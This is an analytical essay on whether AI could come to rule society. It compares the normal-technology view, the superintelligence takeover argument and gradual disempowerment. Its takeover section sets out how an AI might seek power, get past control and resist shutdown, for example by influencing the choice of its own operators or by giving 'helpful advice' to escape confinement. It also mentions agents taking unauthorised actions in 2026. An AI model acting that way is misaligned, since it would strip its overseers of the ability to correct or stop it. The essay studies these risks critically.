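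If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. So A does better by adopting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the technology itself had forced adoption, or that both governments had wanted it.

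Now suppose somebody can impose a penalty of 2 on any state that adopts. If the rival abstains, adopting is then worth 2 and abstaining 3; if the rival adopts, they are worth 0 and 1. Abstaining is now better whatever the rival does. The penalty changes the states' incentives without changing what the technology can do.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. In this game, adopting always brings an advantage of 1, so any certain penalty above 1 is enough to deter it. But if inspectors catch only 40% of adopters, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per adopter, and both states still adopt. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of adopters for that penalty to work. An agreement about something states can hide in an office building therefore needs much heavier penalties than one about something visible from a satellite.

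Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other without an outside enforcer. Each can abstain as long as the other does, and adopt the technology permanently if the other cheats. A cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round, so neither gains by cheating if both give the next round at least half the weight of the present one and cheating is detected. This fails if a single round of advantage could settle the contest, as some people expect with superintelligence. A state or company that holds back alone, as some AI companies did when they paused training in 2026, risks ending up with the worst payoff, 1.

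### Japan and the gun

For a historical test, Dafoe looked for a society that had resisted competitive pressure and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century until 1868. Japanese armies had fought with large numbers of firearms before then. The shogunate brought gunmakers together under central control and paid them stipends not to produce guns, and according to Dafoe, Japan lost the technology.

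Japan kept many guns, but for some two centuries it stopped using them in large-scale war and stopped trying to improve them, which was still remarkable for a warrior society. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers went on owning plenty of guns, mostly to protect their crops from wild animals.

The game fits the case well. Within Japan, the shogun could punish any lord who armed himself. Lords had to spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there when they went home, which made rebellion very dangerous for them. The shogun had no such power over foreign countries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships that moved against the wind without sails, demonstrated his guns, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed,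 ending in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government set out to learn every industrial art the West had.

Japan did renounce the weapon, and the renunciation lasted as long as someone could enforce it on everyone who mattered. It helped a great deal that Japan is an island. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that a country on the steppes of Asia wouldn't have been nearly as free to do this. One well-chosen case can't establish how often competition prevails, and Dafoe says that most cases are less clean. But it is evidence against the idea that a useful weapon always spreads at once, and against the idea that a society can decline one indefinitely by its own decision.

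### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, is the leading attempt to apply the choosing view to AI. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will be an agent in deciding its own future.

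Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their forecast begins with the difference between invention and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, and people and organizations then adopt the products and rearrange their work, each step at its own pace. The usual precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine, which took decades.

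Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, list what slows each step. A model can pass the bar exam and still be of limited use to a law firm, because legal work is different from answering exam questions. A product that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell. Users need time to learn, and laws and professional rules have to adjust. He adds that AI systems have already learned most of what they can from the internet, so further progress requires practice in real settings, which they get only as fast as people allow it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

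The second distinction, between capability and power, bears more directly on whether AI would rule society. A system's capability is what it can do, and its power is what it is in a position to change, so a crude program can have more power than a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep limiting a system's power as its capability grows, by restricting what it can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control, much as factory workers went from manual work to minding machines.

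They also doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of task. In some, such as chess, people are limited by their computing power. In others, such as writing, he sees little room to improve on the best human work. In a third kind, such as medical research, people are limited by a lack of knowledge that they have to gather from the world. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. Even if mathematics turned out to be like chess, that would tell us little about medical research, where reasoning can't replace trials.

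Radiology is their favourite example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. The British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan points out that radiologists don't seem to have kept their jobs because of any particular thing they do better than the software. The example supports his view on jobs, but it is weaker evidence on control, since a hospital can employ many radiologists and still give them so many scans that they sign whatever the software suggests.

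### How fast AI is spreading

Early figures supported the slow view. Narayanan cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Those gains are a quarter of the corresponding shares of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that AI makes people 25 per cent more productive while they are using it, and the total is small because they used it for so little of their working time.

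Counts of firms that use AI need the same care, because they can include both a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that, as of May 2026, AI's effects on work had been normal. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

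All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, but it doesn't yet favor their account over its rivals, because someone who expects an abrupt change in 2030 would also expect an ordinary-looking economy in 2026. Adoption figures also measure how widely AI is used, not how much authority it has. A company where every employee uses AI may still leave every decision to its managers, while an agency that uses a single system might be unable to overrule it.

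### Replies, and what Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the argument's central inference, saying that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right, because the early pace of a change tells us little about where it ends. Electricity spread slowly, and no modern country could now switch it off. If AI followed the same path, people would have decades to make good decisions, but they might still become dependent on it.

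A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, raises a different worry. It interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to eventually take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, which would be extraordinary for a normal technology. When machines replaced physical work, people moved on to mental work, and it's unclear what they would move on to if machines replaced that as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify what they want and supervise the results. But supervision leaves the final decision with people only if they understand the results well enough to have reasons for rejecting them.

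That is also the main difference between Narayanan and Kapoor and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is sufficient without alignment, which means giving AI systems aims that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor assume people can secure an AI system's surroundings. Their critics think this stops working once a system is much better than its supervisors at finding gaps in that security. Adoption figures and the history of electricity can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier technology looked for such gaps.

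Dafoe's mechanism suggests that the normal-technology forecast is strongest where the speed limits apply to every competitor. Medical licensing is a penalty in the sense of the game, because any hospital that replaced its doctors with unapproved software would lose its licence. The limits are weaker between armies, and within AI companies that use their own systems to build the next ones, where there is no licensing board and a lead matters most.

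Narayanan and Kapoor have kept refining their position. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Berkman Klein Center, February 2026), which they wrote with others, proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two agents can both be right 90 per cent of the time, yet one can be easier to control. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of cases, a person can take over those cases, but if it fails on a random tenth, a person has to watch it all the time.

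They have also checked particular claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out with three colleagues that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Toy operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents could have copied one or partly reproduced one from their training data. They still accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Having conceded this about capability, they depend more on their argument about power.

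Kapoor and Narayanan made their most important clarification the day before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI's risks are abnormal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers didn't expect, and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument from slow diffusion was only ever about jobs. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Whether misuse does great harm depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb the damage. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that acted against its operators, so slow diffusion offers little protection there either.

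Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI out of circulation. They prefer to strengthen defences, for example by finding flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. When the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, protesters printed an encryption algorithm's source code on T-shirts, and the government eventually relaxed the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is closer to encryption, because the techniques are well known and rivals can match the best systems within months, so they doubt that anyone could enforce the penalty in the game.

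They acknowledge that defence is difficult because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe an American government in which veto points accumulated over decades make action hard. Even measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements and protection for safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action when they wrote. They are the people best known for arguing that societies can govern AI by normal means, yet they think the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is bad at using them.

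## The view that a superintelligence would take power

Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think the two writers' proposed controls would fail against a superintelligence. These critics argue that such a system would probably have aims nobody intended, would pursue them better without supervision, and would be able to escape that supervision. The result would be a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of a society against the will of the people who ran it.

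### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The fear that machines will take power predates the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes both. Neither explained in much detail how it would happen.

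I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

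Good began that paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1998 he wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, as Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's mistaken prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

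The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked who would hold power after such an explosion. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, so the term doesn't imply rule by AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and could use it to form a singleton.

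In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say they think people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky is the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president.

### The four premises

The argument starts from the claim that an AI system's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers train a modern system until its behaviour scores well, rather than programming its aims directly. Quite different aims can produce the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy.

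According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis," intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system needn't be kind. The thesis is only about what is possible, while Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that present methods will probably produce the wrong goals. As Adler points out in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they don't think the problem is insoluble, but people may get only one try at solving it with a superintelligence.

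AI agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026, which shows that training doesn't reliably keep a system within its instructions. The argument also requires that systems have lasting aims of their own, and the incidents are much weaker evidence for that.

The next premise is that power helps with almost any goal. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful whether a system's goal is to cure diseases or count grains of sand. But seizing power is risky, so a system might not try even if power would be useful to it. Suppose it achieves a share *u* of its goal by obeying, all of it if a takeover succeeds, and none if the takeover fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected share from an attempt is also *p*, so the system gains by trying only when *p* is greater than *u*.

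A system whose goal is to file this year's tax returns correctly might achieve 95 per cent of that goal by obeying, so it would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success to gain by trying to take power. If the goal is instead to prove as many theorems as possible, a system using a single company's computers might achieve only a thousandth of what it could with all the world's, and a one-in-500 chance of success would be enough. The premise therefore applies mainly to open-ended aims, and it remains largely conceptual until someone can tell what kind of aims training produces.

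The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but didn't gamble on using them to subdue the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the reasons for such restraint wouldn't apply to an AI system. For example, few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because gaining that much again would matter less to them than losing what they have. A system that valued every unit of a resource equally would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even.

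The argument also requires the leading system to be far enough ahead in ability to have a decisive advantage. How far ahead a few months' lead puts it depends on how fast ability grows. If ability had a single scale and doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the best systems within months, so the premise seems to require a burst of very fast growth. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, thinks better software alone could produce such a burst within a single year.

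Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, questioned the economics when Katja Grace (2014) hosted a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7*. Another participant had cited an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the project only a modest share of world output, $10 trillion or roughly an eighth of the total at the time. He agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

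The Riemann proof bears on this premise only in part, because being ahead in mathematics doesn't by itself bring control of armies or money.

Finally, the argument requires that nobody could correct the system once it had its advantage. The obvious remedy is to switch it off, but in a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why that might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. A sensible employer might accept all of this advice. Later the machine could replace the operators with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

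Vinge made a similar point about confinement, asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could do a year's worth of thinking while the masters did 32 seconds' worth, and would have plenty of time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might then last forever. A badly run country usually falls behind its neighbours, and its people can emigrate or copy what works elsewhere, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. This premise is entirely conceptual, since no AI system has ever had a decisive advantage and nobody could safely give one that advantage as an experiment.

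### What Wang adds

Wang's essay of 22 November 2026 supports part of this argument. In passages quoted by the news site TheWrap, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better ones, much as Good described. He also doubts that people could control his thousandfold superintelligence. His main reason is that nearly every field could advance faster than people can "understand or monitor".

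He bases that conclusion on AI's progress in mathematics. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports his view that the hardest problems in an American school competition already demanded far more intellect than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. AI systems began solving those problems in December 2024. According to Free Press Journal, he also expects AI systems to automate AI research because he considers it far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis.

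This inference is weaker than it looks, because a task that people find easier isn't always easier for a machine. AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive computers and wait for the results. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps.

In the press accounts, Wang's argument that people could lose control rests on speed and ability. He doesn't argue that a superintelligence would want power, explain how it would get it, or say that a takeover is coming. He criticises people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and he believes AI could give everyone more "agency and empowerment" if companies left what he calls the default path. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote in a follow-up the next day that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for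 months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improvement. Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path.

Wang's worry deserves attention because his position lets him see closely what AI systems can do. But finding something hard to imagine is weak evidence that it can't happen.

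### Ruled or removed

Even a successful takeover might not lead to rule by AI, because the system could kill everyone or ignore people. To rule directly, it would have to keep people alive and govern them.

LessWrong's *Singleton* says that a singleton might obliterate a civilisation on coming to power, or might allow many kinds of organisation within limits. Published scenarios also vary widely. Muehlhauser's timeline includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, and a 1966 forecast by a writer named Cade. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) imagines a superintelligence that outgrows its android body and spreads through the material world, but is inclined to coexist peacefully with everyone else.

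| Scenario | What happens to people | Direct rule? |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1921) | Robots kill all but one of them | No, removal |
| *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Machines keep them safe by interfering in everything, and lobotomise those who resist | Yes |
| Cade (1966) | Nations surrender control to "mechanical ministers", and one supreme authority ends up governing the Earth | Yes |
| Good (1970) | The machine secures its position, then imprisons or executes its opponents | Yes, for as long as it keeps people |
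| Bostrom (2005), one variety of singleton | They live much as they like, within limits that a hidden machine enforces | Yes, over a few matters |
| Bess (2020) | The superintelligence coexists with them | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | They all die | No, removal |

The least obvious case of rule by AI is Bostrom's hidden enforcer, a machine that would act only to guarantee security or carry out a few other basic tasks of government. People might go on electing parliaments and hardly notice it, but it would have final authority over those tasks, and nobody could remove it.

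A superintelligence might also rule people for a time and then remove them. Until there are enough robots to run the power stations and chip factories, a system that wanted to keep operating would need people to do that work. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru had a strong reason to keep and govern the people they defeated, because they wanted those people's labour. A system with enough robots wouldn't have that reason. Something like this happens in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander discusses, where people let AI systems manage more and more of the economy and the systems kill the people once they become an obstacle.

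Ruling people and killing them also require different abilities. The writer Richard Hanania argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns, and he pictured an AI system having to work its way up through normal politics. In Hanania's *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"*, readers answered that killing people would be easier than controlling them, since it doesn't require predicting how millions of people and their governments will react. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* likewise says that domination may be much harder than destruction. If the readers are right, Hanania's objection still counts against AI rule even where it fails against extinction. Evidence that an AI system could do catastrophic harm is therefore only weak evidence that it could govern.

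### Rivals, bottlenecks and fiction

A single system would find it harder to take over if it had many rivals. In a 2007 talk, transcribed by a participant in Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a large "ecology" of AI systems and people under a shared constitution. People probably couldn't keep up with the AI systems, but the systems could monitor one another. Christiano added that war takes a lot of personnel and equipment, so a dominant AI company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. Rivals would also have a motive to act early because, as Zvi observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, which discusses a paper Wang wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it.

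Defenders of the takeover view reply that a balance among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are on people's side. Bostrom says a singleton could form without a leader if advanced agents came to share the same values or all adopted a code that they enforced on one another. A group of AI systems could exclude people this way. A participant in Grace's discussion also suggested that a system might weaken its rivals by disrupting their cooperation, as the Italian mafia did with the police. So rivalry makes a takeover by one system less likely, but does much less to rule out a joint takeover.

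Physical and institutional bottlenecks are another difficulty for this view. A superintelligence couldn't build a factory by intelligence alone, because it would need chips, electricity and often somebody's permission. A critic writing in the magazine Persuasion argues that self-improvement would level off, because virtually all real processes reach a point where no further improvement is possible.

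A system whose abilities levelled off could still be dangerous if they did so far above human level. Ordinary airliners stopped getting faster in the 1960s, but by then they were several times faster than any bird in level flight. A system could also get people to do the physical work that factories require. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, noted in Grace's discussion that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered empires of millions with help from local rebels. He thought an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Other participants pointed out that the Spaniards also owed much of their success to disease and hostage-taking, which makes the comparison less exact. Bottlenecks would probably slow a takeover and give people more chances to notice it, which matters a great deal if the AI's advantage depends on speed.

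The Persuasion critic also calls runaway AI a "persistent trope of science fiction". It is one, and two of the seven scenarios in the table are works of fiction, but an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it's true. Good remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Fiction may still have distorted people's expectations about rule by AI in particular, because novelists need living characters, and a machine that governs people allows for more plot than one that kills everyone.

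The critic also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the argument sounds. AI might help people deflect an asteroid or develop a universal vaccine. Those are good reasons to want capable AI, but a system's ability to do such things doesn't determine how it will use that ability. The critic thinks it preposterous that a system would develop its own goals and decide to exterminate people. This claim directly denies the first premise and needs separate evidence.

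## The view that people would hand power to AI step by step

People could also lose control of society to AI systems that never develop goals of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions by companies, governments and individuals to give AI the work that people used to do. Each decision might make sense to whoever makes it, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks. By the end, people would have little influence over the economy, culture or the state, although nobody had seized power.

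Kulveit and colleagues call this a substantial risk. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he expects it by default, even if AI systems reliably do what their users and developers want, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. He doubts that people would survive it for long.

### The six claims

In outline, Kulveit and colleagues claim that:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
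2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
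5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

On this view, institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still has to keep them alive and willing to work. Nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people, so it's hard to tell how much of people's comfort and freedom depends on their being needed.

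### An economy that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. People in rich countries can buy a cup whenever they like because farmers, drivers and baristas all benefit from supplying it. Customers can pay because most of them do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

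The labour share stayed stable over that century despite tractors, assembly lines and computers, but this is reassuring only if AI turns out to be like those earlier machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it might not be, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others, while AI might do nearly all mental work, including any new tasks.

Firms would have several reasons to make the change. A trained AI system can be copied, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to employees but mostly not to AI systems. And a student who expects software to do all commercial translation soon won't spend five years learning Japanese for a career in it, so translation agencies will find fewer people to hire. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Wang wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt, argues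 that companies would replace managers too, because keeping them would put the companies at an economic disadvantage.

A change that is gradual across the economy may be abrupt in one industry. In the formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms sometimes reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into firms run entirely by people and firms run entirely by machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the firms run by people at once.

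To see what could happen to incomes, suppose that output rises tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 900 |

Workers' income rises by two-thirds, but their share of all income falls to a sixth of what it was. So people can get richer while losing economic influence, and no one could see the loss from wage figures alone. Rising wages may also give little warning of a later fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

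Whether the workers in the example have lost power depends on what power means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales leaves open whether people would be disempowered if AI systems acquired a lot of power, which he defines as things, such as money, that help many different agents pursue many different aims. By that definition the workers have gained power, since they can buy more than before. But their income used to be one and a half times that of the owners of capital and is now a ninth of it, which matters whenever the two groups compete, as in funding an election campaign.

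Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. People keep a good standard of living but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Rising land prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. The supply of land hardly grows, so its price could rise along with output. If both rose tenfold, workers' incomes would buy only a sixth as much land as before, and AI companies could outbid workers for sites, energy and raw materials.

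The example counts only wages, but workers may also own shares, directly or through pension funds. If they owned half of all the capital, their total income would rise from 80 to 550, and their share would fall much less, from 80 per cent to 55. The government could also tax the 900 and distribute the money. And labour's share measures what workers are paid, which can be a poor guide to how much harm a strike would do. Power station staff earn a tiny fraction of national income but could bring a country to a halt within a day.

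*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", though it finds some plausibility in a version where AI systems have moderately wrong aims but don't seek power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership and transfers could keep people comfortable, but doubt that owning capital preserves influence. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The loss took a long time, however, and many aristocrats stayed rich.

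Other formal models don't settle the matter, because their results depend heavily on what they assume about people's usefulness. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income. It assumes that wages fall exponentially as AGI does more of the work, so the collapse it derives in that power follows largely from this assumption. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) includes models in which people and AI work together, and the loss of economic control is less severe in these.

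### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them, which limits the harm they can do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

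AI removes that limit if machines can create ideas, pass them on and consume them. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

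Relative disempowerment in culture might look pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand most of the culture around them, or it would manipulate them for purposes unrelated to their welfare.

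People already take a lot of advice from AI, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of language models, warns against treating all deference as a loss. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on fixing a tap has given up nothing important. Relying on AI becomes a problem when it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AI systems with these problems still outcompeted people working alone, more and more important work would reflect values that people don't hold.

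### States that need fewer citizens

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this dependence helped make states more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

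If most tax came from AI companies, governments would have less to gain from educated and contented citizens. If machines did the policing and fighting, fewer people would be in a position to refuse unpopular orders, and governments could use AI surveillance to break up protests as they were starting. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might also become too complicated for citizens to challenge. In the relative version of this outcome, crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve, while voting mattered less. In the absolute version, the state would suppress people's basic freedoms.

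The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses this comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is clearly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, because many live comfortably but none can vote the government out. Norway is a counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. However, it was already a democracy before it had oil income, and it also taxes its workers heavily. A state's dependence on its citizens therefore seems to matter, but so do the institutions in place when that dependence weakens.

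### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on one another can do damage, though people might hope it would let the state restrain the economy, or culture restrain the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly use its profits to lobby for looser rules and to make people more comfortable with AI doing human jobs, and so earn more.

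They also think that attempts to repair one system can put more strain on another, which they call shifting the burden. In the example above, a government that wanted to restore workers' share of income to 60 per cent would have to give them 500 of the 900 that goes to capital. Workers would then have 600, ten times as much as at the start, but five-sixths of it would come from the government. Being able to cut off most of their income would give the government a lot of power over them, and they'd be paying little of the tax that used to give them leverage over it. The transfer might still be a good idea, and would work best if citizens had secure legal rights to the money and a vote that still counted.

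*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) claims that people would hand power to AI mainly because of short-sightedness. It argues that institutions would come to see human deliberation as a slow and costly bottleneck and remove it. Some institutions probably would, but the claim about short-sightedness seems too strong, because a far-sighted company might also remove human deliberation if its rivals were about to.

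### Can something rule without meaning to?

None of the three tests for direct rule (the last word, obedience and removal) requires intention. An AI system could therefore rule without wanting to, and without anyone planning it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people keep their formal authority after losing their influence. The royal assent is a partial precedent, since British monarchs lost the power to refuse it in practice, though Parliament never abolished their right to do so.

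Suppose laws still need a vote in parliament, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to propose, how to word them and what the existing law means. A minister who dislikes the pension plan she gets can order another. If she can check that the new plan does what she asked for, she has the final say. But if she needs a second AI system to check it, and nobody on her staff could tell whether that system was wrong, her final say is mainly a formality. The plan would still go out under her name, so officials would carry it out as usual.

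Removal is the hardest test to apply. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI in such a society to a power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm, and expects people to lose the skills they would need to take over again. But a country can sometimes bear great harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of regaining their influence. A country that could retrain its officials over twenty years and run its services badly in the meantime would depend heavily on AI, but AI would not yet rule it.

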